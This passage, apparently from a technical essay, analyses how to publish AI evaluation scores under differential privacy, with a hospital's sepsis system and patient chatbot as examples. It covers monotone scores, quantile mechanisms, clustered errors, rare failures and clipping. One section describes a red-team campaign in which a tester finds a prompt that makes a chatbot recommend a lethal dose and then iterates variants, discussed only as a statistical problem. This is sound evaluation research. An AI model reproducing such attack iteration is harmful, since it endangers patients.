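Several scores in the lower half of the table can be computed from monotone counts. F1 is 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of cases the system found, b the number of false alarms and c the number of missed cases. The hospital can release the three counts privately, each with a share of the privacy budget, and compute F1 from them without using any more of the budget. The area under the curve can be computed from the numbers of positive and negative cases and the number of pairs that the system ranks correctly. (Both members of a pair are in the subsample with probability p², so for p = 0.1 the pair count must be multiplied by 100.) The median can be approximated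 by a monotone statistic, the 100th-longest delay in a subsample, counted as 0 if there are fewer than 100 records. This value never falls when a record is added, and in a subsample of about 200 it is close to the median.

If adding a record can lower a score by at most a known amount c, adding c to the score for every record in the subsample makes it monotone. Linder and colleagues use a version of this method inside one of their wrappers. If a record can also raise the score by at most c, the hospital hardly needs the method, because Laplace noise will do. It is more useful for a score such as net cost, where one record can add any amount but save at most €100.

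### A wrong sign is enough to reveal a patient

Even a slightly non-monotone score can destroy the privacy guarantee, not just make the answer less accurate. For example, let f be 0 if the subsample contains one particular patient's record, and 1 otherwise. Let p = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, and let the list have τ = 31 entries. Median-of-quantiles needs about this many entries for a function with two possible values at ε = 1 and β = 0.1%.

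If the patient isn't in the dataset, f is 1 on every subsample and all 31 quantiles are 1. If the patient is in the dataset, the record appears in 20% of the subsamples, so every quantile at a level up to 20% is 0. The ratio between neighbouring levels is 1.1/0.8 = 1.375, and counting down from 100% gives

100%, 72.7%, 52.9%, 38.5%, 28.0%, 20.3%, 14.8%, …

Only the top six levels are above 20%. One record changed all the other 25 quantiles from 1 to 0, whereas interleaving allows a shift of one place.

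The exponential mechanism then cannot hide the difference. With the correction for ties from the previous section, it publishes 0 with probability 99.99% if the patient is in the dataset and about 1 in 5 million if not. The ratio of these probabilities should be at most 2.7, apart from the small allowance for δ, but it is more than 5 million. Without the correction, the release is noisier but still not private, since it publishes 1 with probability 5% in one case and 50% in the other.

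This f can only fall when a record is added, so the hospital could have changed its sign. Let f instead be 1 if the subsample contains the patient's record and 0 otherwise. With the patient in the dataset, f is still 0 on 80% of subsamples, so only the highest of the 31 quantiles changes. The mechanism publishes 1 about once in 5 million releases without the patient and once in 2 million with the patient. Before rounding, the ratio is e, which is the limit for ε = 1. The original f contains the same information, but the mechanism does not protect it.

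Smaller subsamples make the breach milder because the patient's record appears in fewer of them. The table gives the probability that the mechanism publishes 0 for the original f when the patient is in the dataset. Without the patient, that probability is about 1 in 5 million in every row.

| p | γ | ε | Length of list | Quantiles that change | Probability of publishing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
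| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 31 | 25 | 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 31 | 10 | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 1 | 31 | 0 | 1 in 5 million |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 62 | 22 | 1.1% |

In the second row, one release in 250 nearly proves that the patient is in the data, although the hospital has promised δ = one in a million. The third row uses γ = p/2, as Brown and colleagues do in their proof. The lowest level in the list is then 10.2%, and an event with a probability of 5% is too rare to affect it. But this choice of γ doesn't guarantee protection. If the hospital halves ε for stronger privacy, it needs a list twice as long. The longer list reaches down to rarer events, and the breach returns.

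A programmer can write such a function by accident. Many programs return 0 when they cannot read a record, for example because a field is missing. If one patient's record has this defect and p = 0.2, a fifth of all runs return 0, and most of the list drops to 0 as well. If the program instead returns the highest possible value, it stays monotone and only the top of the list changes.

Monotonicity has to follow from the definition of the score, because testing cannot establish it. The hospital could add random records to random subsamples and check whether the score ever falls, but in the example only one record in 2,000 would ever show the problem. Passing the test also wouldn't establish monotonicity on the neighbouring datasets, which the guarantee has to cover and which the hospital doesn't have. And if the hospital cancels a release because the test fails, the cancellation itself depends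 on the records and may reveal something about them.

### Models that learn from the records

In the examples so far, the AI system was finished before the test. Now suppose the hospital retrains a sepsis system on its own patients' records and wants to publish how many cases in a public test set the retrained system gets right. The private records are now the training data, so for each subsample S, the program trains a model on S and counts its correct answers on the test set.

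This score is not monotone for any learner that can learn something false. If a model has learned to recognise sepsis and we keep adding records with the wrong diagnosis to its training data until it learns the opposite, its score falls, so at least one of the added records must have lowered it. Differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, so this counterexample is enough to rule out treating the score as monotone. However, the example uses deliberately wrong records, so it does not show whether adding ordinary data can also lower the score.

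Learning curves on ordinary data are non-monotone fairly often. For *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained more than twenty kinds of model on growing portions of 72 classification datasets, 25 times each with different random splits, and recorded the error on held-out data. They counted a curve as non-monotone only if the error rose significantly between two training sizes, after correcting for the number of pairs compared. By this standard, 11% of the curves were non-monotone. The test could produce up to 5% false alarms in the worst case, so some of these may not be real, but the strict correction will also have missed some non-monotone curves. An earlier version of the database, with a quarter as many training sizes, had led to the conclusion that the large majority of curves are well-behaved.

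The falls take two main forms. In peaking, the error rises to a maximum and then improves again with more data. In dipping, it rises and does not recover. Yan and colleagues found significant peaking in 4% of curves and dipping in 7%, but the rates differ greatly between learners. If one also counts curves that break the rule of diminishing returns, 2% of the curves were irregular for gradient-boosted trees, 28% for a simple neural network and 58% for one type of support vector machine. Standardising the inputs removed most of the neural network's irregular curves, but it made little difference for most learners.

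Subsampling can make peaking worse. For linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, the peak occurs when the number of training records is about equal to the number of measurements per record. A hospital with 2,000 patients and 200 measurements for each is far past the peak when it trains on all its data. With p = 0.1, every run would train on about 200 records, which would put it at the peak.

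Nobody has fully explained why performance sometimes falls with more training data. In the general model of learning in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a curve can fall only if the learner forgets or a distribution in the model changes over time. Neither seems an obvious fit for models trained from scratch on random subsets of a fixed dataset, and Yan and colleagues call the causes an open problem. Their evidence is limited to tabular data and models with default settings, so we can't infer from it how often a large language model gets worse with more fine-tuning data.

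Even a steadily rising learning curve would not show that the hospital's score is safe to use. *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) studies PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a learner must do well with high probability. It looks for conditions under which learners are monotone, and derives learning curves on which average performance improves steadily. But a learning curve is an average over many random training sets, and the privacy proof requires a score that never falls on any of them. A falling curve is still enough to show that a score is unsafe to use.

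### Losses that a computer only approximates

The smallest total loss on the training records is monotone if no record has a negative loss, even for a learner whose held-out score is not monotone. Squared error is never negative, and neither is the log-loss for a diagnosis, because a probability is never above 1. The log-loss for a continuous measurement, such as blood pressure, can be negative because it uses a probability density, which can be above 1.

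A computer often gets only close to this minimum. Suppose the true minimum is 100.0 on a subsample and 100.3 after adding one more record. If the search stops first at 101.0 and then at 100.3, the computed loss falls by 0.7. Even a tiny fall can cause problems in median-of-quantiles if it crosses the boundary between two values the mechanism can publish.

Brown and colleagues' repair is the same as for net cost. If the computed loss is never more than γ above the true minimum, the hospital adds γ for every record in the subsample and then subtracts the average amount added, γpn. Here γ is the error of the search, not the slack in the quantile-finder. Because subsamples vary in size, this leaves an error of about γ√(pn). To keep that below an acceptable error α, γ must be at most about α/√(pn). For subsamples of 200 records with a total loss of about 100, an error of 1% means α = 1, so the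 search must come within 0.07 of the true minimum every time.

This is realistic for a regression. Least squares has an exact solution, and for logistic regression and other convex problems the hospital can add a fixed penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² on the model's coefficients θ. The penalised minimum is still monotone, because each record still adds zero or more for every θ. With the penalty, the value the search has reached is within ‖g‖²/(2μ) of the minimum, where g is the gradient at the current point. The program can calculate this bound at each step and stop once it is below γ.

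For a neural network there is no comparable check. The loss can have many local minima, and a gradient near zero shows only that the search has reached one of them or some other flat place. Since losses cannot be negative, the loss reached can exceed the minimum by at most its own value. A network large enough to memorise its training records may bring the total down to 0.01, so γ = 0.01 is safe for that subsample. But the hospital would then be publishing a number that is practically zero for every dataset the network can memorise. When the loss stays well above zero and would be worth publishing, nobody knows how much a better search could lower it. And γ has to hold for every subset of every possible dataset, so experience with typical training runs is not enough.

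The hospital can avoid the search by choosing a short list of finished models before it looks at the records, for example ten versions of a system that the developer has already released. Computing the smallest total loss among the ten takes only addition and comparison, so the result is exact and therefore monotone.

### Random answers and judges that compare

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same system may pass on a record in one run and fail on it in another. The number of failures in a given subsample is then random, while Brown and colleagues' theorems are about deterministic functions.

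Fresh randomness is harmless if the score is monotone for every fixed set of random choices. Suppose the choices are made in advance, separately for each record. Once they are fixed, the number of failures is a monotone function of the dataset, so the bound for neighbouring datasets holds. Averaging both sides over the choices preserves the bound. Fixing the random seed, as engineers often do to make tests repeatable, can be worse than leaving it free. If all records take their random numbers from one fixed sequence, adding a record shifts the numbers used for the records after it. Some of those records may change from failures to passes, and the failure count may fall.

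The simplest solution is to run the system once on each record, with separate randomness, and store the result for the quantile-finder to use. This is also the only practical way. With p = 0.1 and a list of 20 entries, the quantile-finder computes the score 5.8 million times, on about 200 records each time. Without stored results, that would take over a billion answers from the AI system instead of 2,000. If one answer per record seems too erratic, the hospital can collect ten per record and store the fraction that failed. The sum of these fractions is still monotone.

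Stored results don't help when the result for one patient depends on other patients. This can happen if the system keeps a memory from one case to the next, or if answers are graded together. Many evaluations use a second language model as a judge, and it is cheaper to show the judge ten answers at once. The judge may then fail a mildly careless answer when the other nine are good, but pass it when one of them is dangerous. Adding the dangerous answer adds one failure but may turn several others into passes, so the total number of failures can fall.

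If the hospital stores the grades from such a session, one patient's record may have influenced all ten. By group privacy, ε = 1 for each stored grade then becomes ε = 10 for the patient, so one patient's record could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 22,000. The hospital can instead treat each group of ten patients as one record, provided it forms the groups without looking at the patients' data, but this leaves only 200 records. The better option is for the judge to grade each answer alone, against written criteria and sample answers that do not come from the private data.

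### What to do with the other scores

None of these repairs works for some scores, such as the number of correct answers from a retrained model. In principle, one can make any function f monotone by replacing f(S) with the largest value that f takes on any subset of S, which is the idea behind the wrappers described earlier. *Beyond Local Sensitivity via Down Sensitivity* notes that the new function may or may not be a good substitute for the old one. Steinke and Steinke give the example of a sum, which becomes the sum of its positive terms. The difference between two systems' failure counts would then become the number of records that only system A fails, and the records that only system B fails would no longer count. The result is worse for a failure rate, which becomes 100% as soon as there is a single failure, because the subset containing only that record has a failure rate of 100%.

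Linder and colleagues therefore consider only subsets above a minimum size. Suppose a subsample has 200 records with 4 failures, and the minimum is 160. The highest failure rate comes from leaving out 40 passes, which gives 4/160, or 2.5% instead of 2%. In general, if a subsample has at least 160 records and no more than 160 failures, the result is just the failure count divided by the fixed number 160. For a function without such a shortcut, the program would have to try about 10⁴² subsets of 160 records for each subsample of 200.

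Steinke and Steinke avoid this by taking the maximum over a few subsets that they choose in advance. Their function doesn't work well with the quantile-finder, because it counts a subset only if all its records are present, and a random subsample with p = 0.1 contains all of a given block of 71 patients with probability 10⁻⁷¹. Brown and colleagues hope their work will lead to efficient algorithms for arbitrary functions, but they do not have one.

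The remaining option is to use wrappers that don't need monotonicity, which work better for a dataset of this size than the theory might suggest. Suppose the hospital wants to publish only whether its retrained system gets more than 80% of the public test cases right. With ε = 1, δ = one in a million and triples from 30 blocks of patients, Steinke and Steinke's method needs 4,060 runs on 200 records each, as calculated earlier. A computer can find the smallest set of blocks that accounts for every "yes" by checking at most about a billion sets. The quantile-finder with p = 0.1 also uses about 200 records per run, but for a yes-or-no question with β = 0.1% it needs about 170 million runs, by the formula from the earlier section, and a monotone score.

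The hospital cannot learn from either method how well a model trained on all 2,000 patients would perform. The published result is for models trained on 200 patients, and if the learning curve has a peak or a dip between those sizes, that result may overstate performance at 2,000.

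## Dependent records and rare failures

If a score is monotone, the hospital can release it privately whatever records it has collected. Whether the released number is also close to the truth depends on where the records came from. Brown and colleagues state the condition for a function f and a distribution D together. There must be a fixed number ν and a function N such that a dataset Z of n independent draws from D satisfies

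Pr[|f(Z)/n − ν| ≥ α] ≤ β whenever n ≥ N(α) + ln(1/β)/α².

N(α) is the number of records needed for f to stabilize, and the second term is the number added for confidence. If f counts failures, f(Z)/n is the failure rate in the sample, ν is the rate in the population, and N(α) is practically zero. For an error of 5 percentage points and β = 1%, the second term is about 1,840 records, not counting any extra records needed for privacy.

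This assumption matters for inferring ν from the results on subsamples. Privacy does not depend on it, and neither does the guarantee that compares the published value with those results.

That step is easy to overlook because ν describes a population, not the test set. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) calls performance on a benchmark's questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Readers of a hospital's score usually want to know how the system will do on other patients, which is a question about the population.

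### Several questions about one document

Suppose the hospital tests a system that reads discharge letters. The test has 2,000 questions, 40 about each of 50 letters. The system misreads five letters and fails every question about them but answers all the other questions correctly, so its failure rate is 10%.

With p = 0.1, a typical subsample has questions about 49 of the 50 letters. The subsamples therefore cover nearly the same letters, and their failure rates have a standard deviation of only 2.1 percentage points. Across new sets of 50 letters from the hospital, the standard deviation would be 4.2 points, so the agreement between subsamples makes the result look twice as precise as it is.

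With 2,000 independent questions, the spread across subsamples would err in the other direction. It would still be 2.1 points, while the true error would be only 0.7. Statisticians describe the difference with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Grouping multiplies the variance of an average by this factor. In the example ρ is 1, so the design effect is 40, and the hospital would need 40 times as many questions for the same precision. When failures are fairly rare, the spread across subsamples becomes too narrow once the design effect exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is 9 for p = 0.1 and 19 for p = 0.05.

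Some language-model evaluations reach such values. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that accounts for groups:

SE² = SE²_naive + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that the formula also works when some passages have much more repetitive questions than others. Miller applied it to Anthropic's models on three evaluations. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, reports a more extreme case. It has about 45 variant questions for each of a limited number of rules, and the average correlation within a rule is 0.896.

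| Evaluation | What grouped questions share | Questions | Clustered error divided by naive error | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | a passage | 3,498 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | one problem in ten languages | 2,500 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| DROP | a passage | 9,622 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| DiagnosticIQ | a maintenance rule | about 5,200 | about 6 | 127 to 133 |

For a model that scores 75% on DiagnosticIQ, the 95% confidence interval widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. Three leading models that score within a point of one another are therefore statistically indistinguishable.

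A hospital cannot measure one design effect and use it for every score. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) studies cutoffs, such as the value that 95% of results fall below. The design effect for a cutoff depends on whether members of a group tend to fall on the same side of it. In one collection, about 1,000 rows drawn as whole documents were equivalent to 217 independent rows for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile. The correlation between the scores themselves can fail to reveal this dependence. For a set of reading-comprehension questions, Noonan estimated a correlation of −0.003 between scores within a paragraph, but 0.064 for whether a score was above the 90th percentile.

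Repeated grading also produces dependent records. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that treating a language model's ten ratings of one item as independent makes the standard error too small by a median factor of 2.7. For the most consistent model, ten ratings were equivalent to 1.116 independent ones, and twenty were equivalent to 1.123. Repeated ratings of one answer should therefore go into one record.

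*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, fixes this problem for ordinary error bars by resampling whole groups. The quantile-finder can do the same by tossing one coin per letter instead of one per question. The spread then shows how little the hospital knows. A subsample now has about five letters, and 59% of subsamples include none of the five letters that the system misread.

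Fifty groups would be a small sample even without privacy protection. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the usual clustered standard errors fail on small evaluations, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups works among the methods it compares.

### Many conversations from one person

When the groups are people, dependence between records affects privacy as well as accuracy. Suppose the hospital runs a chatbot for discharged patients and collects 2,000 conversations from 250 people. One person had 40 of these conversations, and the chatbot gave bad advice in all of them. The hospital treats each conversation as a record and publishes the number of failures with Laplace noise at ε = 1. The true count is 60 with this person and 20 without. Noise of this size cannot hide a difference of 40, so anyone who knows roughly how many failures to expect from the other patients can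 tell whether this person is in the data.

Group privacy guarantees the person only ε = 40, which is practically no protection. The quantile method also fails, because 40 conversations can shift the list of quantiles by 40 places, and the lists in the earlier examples had about 40 entries.

The 2023 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, final version 2025) defines a privacy guarantee by both ε and the unit of privacy. Published systems don't always protect the unit people care about. *Urania* (2025), a method for summarising how people use chatbots, protects individual conversations but leaves protecting all of a user's conversations as an open problem.

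The hospital could set ε to 1/40 per conversation, but the noise would then have a scale of 40. Treating each person as one record is usually better. The quantile-finder then tosses one coin per person and keeps either all of that person's conversations or none. The number of failures never falls when a person joins, so the interleaving proof applies unchanged, and ε = 1 now covers everything one person contributed. The number of runs stays the same.

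Grouping the conversations by person leaves only 250 records instead of 2,000. With p = 0.1, each run uses about 25 people, and subsample-and-aggregate with 28 blocks would put about nine in each block. If each person's eight or so conversations tend to fail or succeed together, the results on subsamples spread up to √8, or about 2.8, times as widely as before. So if the hospital uses average-of-quantiles and keeps the width α that suited single conversations, it will often get no answer.

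Heavy users increase the spread, and capping each person's contribution reduces it. Knop and Steinke use such a cap to limit the noise in their counts. The quantile method is private without a cap but may need one to be accurate. A cap also changes what the score measures. If the hospital counts at most five failures per person, it records only five of the 40 pieces of bad advice. People who rely on a chatbot that heavily may be the ones it harms most.

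Privacy and accuracy can require different ways of grouping data into records. Privacy requires everything one person contributed to be in the same record, while accuracy requires the same of items that tend to fail together. If one patient appears in several discharge letters, making each letter a record does not protect the patient, so the hospital has to merge those letters. If many letters mention several patients each, these mergers can combine most of the collection into one record.

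### Prompts that follow earlier failures

Safety testers often base each prompt on the chatbot's answer to the previous one. Suppose a tester's twelfth prompt is the first to make the chatbot recommend a lethal dose. The tester uses the remaining 88 prompts to try variants of it, and 60 of them also work, so 61 of the 100 prompts produce failures.

These prompts are not independent draws from any distribution, so there is no ν for the failure rate to approach. The 61% mostly reflects when the tester happened to find a trick that worked and how long they kept trying variants of it. The subsamples will still agree fairly well, because nearly all of them consist of those variants.

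Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts a campaign like this as one trial, not a hundred. An independent repetition has to start from the beginning, with a different tester or random seed and no shared information. Even prompts written in advance often come from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

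Counting each campaign as one record leaves few records, though each can be very informative. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on a fixed benchmark, when the question is whether the system's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. But private methods need many records, however informative each one is. With 28 blocks, subsample-and-aggregate would need at least 28 separate campaigns.

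Follow-up prompts can also weaken privacy. If a tester sees the system fail on one patient's unusual combination of drugs and writes ten variants, that patient's information is in eleven records. To protect the patient, the hospital has to treat all eleven as a single unit. If the result for that patient shapes the tester's whole strategy from then on, the hospital can only protect the patient safely by treating the entire campaign as the unit.

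### A different population

None of the remedies so far helps if the hospital tests the system on one kind of patient and uses it on another. Suppose the records are independent, each from a different person, and all from the surgical wards. The subsamples give similar scores, and the mechanism releases a score that is accurate for surgical patients. If the hospital then uses the system in its geriatric wards, that score may be far off, and neither more surgical records nor a larger ε would reveal this.

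Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on the test distribution does not limit the failure rate in deployment unless one assumes some link between the two. All the failures could come from inputs that the test almost never samples but real users submit constantly. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another but 0.057 with the real requests. This shows only that the benchmarks do not resemble ordinary use. They may be much closer to real attacks, for which Kaur knows of no large public collection.

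The hospital can correct for differences it knows about. If 20% of its test patients are over eighty, compared with 40% of the patients who will use the system, it can count each failure on an older patient as 2 and every other failure as 0.75. The weighted count is still monotone as long as the weights are fixed public numbers. But the weights correct only for age, so if the older surgical patients are healthier than those in the geriatric wards, the weighted score will still be too optimistic.

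### When failures are rare

A private score can miss rare, severe failures even when the records are independent draws from the right population. Suppose the system failed severely on five of 2,000 such patients. With p = 0.05, a subsample contains none of the five with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Median-of-quantiles will therefore almost certainly publish zero. With ε = 1, β = 5%, γ = p/2 and the correction for ties, the list has 44 entries, and 40 of them are zero. The probability of publishing any other number is about 4 in a million. A larger p does not solve the problem, because five records can raise at most the five highest entries above zero.

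The mechanism can publish zero even when there are many more failures. With 35 severe failures, it would still do so about 12% of the time. A reader who takes a published zero as a true count could therefore underestimate the failure rate. By the rule of three, a true count of zero in 2,000 independent records puts the failure rate below about 3/2,000, or 0.15%, with 95% confidence. But 35 failures in 2,000 records is a rate of 1.75%, more than ten times as high.

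A better mechanism could do more with five failures, but group privacy limits every private method. Imagine that the hospital publishes only an alarm or no alarm, and let k be the number of severe failures. For δ = 0,

Pr[alarm with k failures] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[alarm with none].

If the alarm is to sound with probability 5% when there are no failures and 95% when there are k, then e^(kε) must be at least 19, and hence

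k ≥ ln(19)/ε.

That is 3 failures at ε = 1 and 30 at ε = 0.1. The true requirement is somewhat higher, because differential privacy also limits how quickly the probability of no alarm can fall. If the alarm sounds with probability a, one more failure can raise this to at most

min{e^ε · a, 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − a)}.

Starting from a false-alarm rate of 5% and applying this limit once per failure gives the highest possible probability of an alarm:

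| Severe failures | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 76.8% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 13.6% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 75.1% |
| 47 | over 99.99% | 95.5% |

A reliable alarm therefore takes 5 failures at ε = 1 and 47 at ε = 0.1. Allowing a δ of one in a million hardly changes these numbers.

At ε = 1, an ordinary noisy count comes close to the limit. If the hospital sounds the alarm whenever the count plus Laplace noise is above 2.5, false alarms occur 4.1% of the time, and five failures set off the alarm 95.9% of the time. Median-of-quantiles can answer the same yes-or-no question, with f equal to 1 if a subsample contains any severe failure. With p = 0.05 and β = 5%, it would sound the alarm for five failures only 1.8% of the time, although its false alarms are also rarer, at about 0.03%.

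No differentially private method can reliably detect a single failure. If one record could reliably set off the alarm, the alarm would reveal that such a record exists, which is the disclosure that differential privacy is meant to prevent. Knop and Steinke make the same point about lists of items, where a private method by design cannot identify items that appear only once or a few times.

In many safety evaluations, however, people need to know about a single event. A chatbot that has once talked a patient into an overdose needs attention, whatever its average score. Kaur calculates how much evidence one failure in a test of 520 prompts provides about whether a system's failure rate is a given value or half of it. If the given value is 1 in 10,000, one failure provides about 26 times as much evidence as no failures. If it is 1 in 100, no failures is the stronger evidence. A private score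 can therefore be useful for common failures, but for the rarest ones it hides the more informative outcome.

One reply is that severe failures don't belong in a published score anyway. Differential privacy restricts what the hospital publishes, but authorised staff or a regulator can still read the five records under a duty of confidentiality. The hospital would publish the differentially private score for common failures, and the reviewers would investigate each severe one. Kaur's argument supports this division for the rarest harms, where no benchmark of realistic size can establish safety and evaluators need other evidence.

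The reply is good, but the public then has to trust the reviewers, since no one can confirm from the score that they found nothing. The review can also leak information. If the hospital withdraws the system the day after the reviewers meet, outsiders can infer that the reviewers found something serious, and the ε of the published score does not bound what that decision reveals. Most people would accept this disclosure to protect other patients, but the hospital should not describe the whole process as differentially private.

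## Three ways to release a score, compared in numbers

Suppose the hospital wants to publish an ordinary pass rate. Its system passed on 1,600 of 2,000 independent records, or 80%. The hospital chooses ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, accepts a 5% chance of an inaccurate answer, and will publish one of 100 possible values, the whole percentages from 1% to 100%. The Laplace mechanism, subsample-and-aggregate and median-of-quantiles can all release this rate, but they differ greatly in accuracy and in the resources they need.

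### A pass rate

Changing one record changes the pass rate by at most 1/2,000, so the Laplace mechanism adds noise of scale 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. With 95% probability the noise is within 0.0005 × ln 20, or 0.15 points, of zero. The sampling error is much larger. For 2,000 independent records it is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000) = 0.0089,

or 0.9 points. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.0007, which raises the total only to 0.0090. A 95% confidence interval for the pass rate in the population grows from ±1.75 to ±1.76 points, so privacy costs the hospital almost nothing.

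For subsample-and-aggregate, the hospital can use the exponential mechanism to choose a value near the median of the block results. To meet the 5% limit it needs (4/ε) · ln(100/0.05) = 30.4 results, which we round up to 32. Each block has 62 or 63 records, and its pass rate has a standard deviation of about 5 points. Near the median there are about 2.5 block results per percentage point, so a value becomes about 3.5 times less likely with each further point from the median. The hospital will usually publish a number within two points of 80%, after only 32 evaluations of the score.

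Median-of-quantiles applies the same private step to 32 quantiles. For p = 0.05 and γ = p/2, the ratio between levels is r = 1.025/0.95 = 1.079, and the lowest level is η = 1/r³² = 0.088. The number of runs is

2 · ln(4/δ) / (γη)² = 30.4 / (0.025 × 0.088)² ≈ 6.3 million.

The middle entry of the list is at level 1/r¹⁶, or 30%. A subsample contains 80 passes on average, with a standard deviation of 8.7, and each pass counts as one percentage point. The 30% quantile is 75 passes, so the middle entry is 75%. The hospital publishes a number from 74% to 77% with a probability of about 80%.

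Larger subsamples make matters worse:

| p | Average records per run | Runs | Level of the middle entry | Middle entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 60 | 2.5 million | 48% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 6.3 million | 30% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 234 million | 8.5% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 400 | 2.2 trillion | 0.6% | 70% |

As p rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the spread of the subsample results falls from 8.7 to 4 points, but the middle entry moves from 0.5 to 2.5 standard deviations below the average.

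At p = 0.03 the middle entry is close to the median, and the hospital publishes a number within two points of 80% nearly nine times out of ten. It can choose p this way in advance because the levels do not depend on the data. A p this small works for a pass rate, since 60 records give the same rate on average as 2,000, but it would not work for a score that needs hundreds of records to be meaningful. The hospital could also keep p = 0.05 and correct for the bias, because it knows exactly how counts behave on subsamples. But anyone who knows that much about a score can add Laplace noise instead.

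Average-of-quantiles needs too many runs to be practical. As calculated earlier, its list has about 480 entries at these settings, which requires about 10³⁶ runs at p = 0.05. Smaller subsamples reduce the number of runs, but with γ = p/2 the minimum is still 500 million, at p = 0.0014, where a subsample has about three records. Even unlimited computing power would not make the method useful at p = 0.05, because every entry it might average comes from about the lowest millionth of the subsample results, where the pass rate is 42% or less.

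| Method | Evaluations of the score | Typical result when the true rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace mechanism | 1 | within 0.15 points |
| Subsample-and-aggregate | 32 | within about 2 points |
| Median-of-quantiles, p = 0.03 | 2.5 million | within about 2 points |
| Median-of-quantiles, p = 0.05 | 6.3 million | 3 to 6 points too low |
| Average-of-quantiles, p = 0.05 | about 10³⁶ | no answer, or about 40 points too low |

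The hospital should therefore use the Laplace mechanism when the score is an average of results with fixed limits. The other methods are worth considering only when one record can change the score by an unknown or unlimited amount.

### Total harm, and the use of clipping

One such score is the total harm a chatbot did, where each person could have any number of conversations with it. Suppose a doctor assigns harm points to each bad answer. Of 2,000 patients, 1,900 have no points, 80 have 5 each, 19 have 20 each, and one patient who talked to the chatbot every night has 400. The total is 1,180. Another patient could have had 4,000 points, so the global sensitivity has no useful upper bound.

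The standard remedy is clipping, which Fang and colleagues call truncation. The hospital chooses a cap C, counts at most C points for each person, and adds Laplace noise of scale C/ε to the clipped total. No person can now change the total by more than C. A low cap discards real harm, while a high cap requires more noise:

| Cap per person | Clipped total | Average size of the noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
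| 5 | 500 | 5 |
| 20 | 800 | 20 |
| 100 | 880 | 100 |
| 400 | 1,180 | 400 |

With a cap of 400, the clipped total is exact, but the noise is about a third as large as the total. Lowering the cap to 20 makes the noise small, but the hospital then reports 380 points too few, all from one patient.

The hospital must fix the cap in advance from public knowledge or choose it privately, because picking the best row by looking at the records would reveal something about them. One private method, Race-to-the-Top, as Knop and Steinke describe it, computes private lower bounds for caps of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and publishes the highest bound. Each cap uses part of the privacy budget, so the method doubles the cap at each step instead of trying every value.

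Median-of-quantiles needs no cap. Suppose the hospital reports the total in steps of 100 up to 9,900, which again gives 100 possible values. With p = 0.05 and one coin per patient, the middle entry of the list is 500, and the hospital publishes 500 or 600 with about 80% probability. The target of the shifted inverse mechanism is 480, the total without the 16 heaviest contributors. A cap of 20 does better than either in this example. All these methods miss most of the harm to the patient with 400 points, because they must hide whether any one patient is in the data.

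Tests on larger datasets also favour clipping for plain sums. Fang and colleagues used TPC-H, a standard benchmark database of artificial orders, with ε = 1. For the total quantity that 150,000 customers had bought, their shifted inverse mechanism had an average error of 0.11%. A private version of the database system ZetaSQL, which clips contributions, had an average error of 0.003%. The shifted inverse mechanism was more accurate for quantiles. The median profit on a part was 19.9, and the average error was 0.02 for the shifted inverse mechanism and 6.6 for ZetaSQL. These averages leave out the 20 best and 20 worst of 100 trials, so they don't show how bad a rare failure can be.

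Simple clipping stops working when several people share a record. If a discharge letter names three patients, the hospital cannot cap each patient's contribution separately, because the same letter counts towards all three. The previous section suggested merging all linked letters into one record, but this can leave very few records. Fang and colleagues instead let a record belong to several people, so removing a person removes every record that involves them. A linear program then finds how far the total can fall when a given number of people are removed. On a count of 240,000 order lines that each belonged to both a customer and a supplier, their method had an error of 0.6%, compared with 1.3% for Race-to-the-Top. An older method, the recursive mechanism, had an error of 0.07%, but it took 52 minutes, compared with 51 seconds for theirs, and exceeded a six-hour limit on several other tasks.

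The quantile-finder can also handle shared letters. It keeps each patient independently with probability p, and keeps a letter only if it keeps every patient named in it. Adding a patient still cannot lower the total, so the interleaving bound applies. But with p = 0.1, a letter that names three patients appears in only one subsample in a thousand, so rare letters of this kind would hardly affect the published total.

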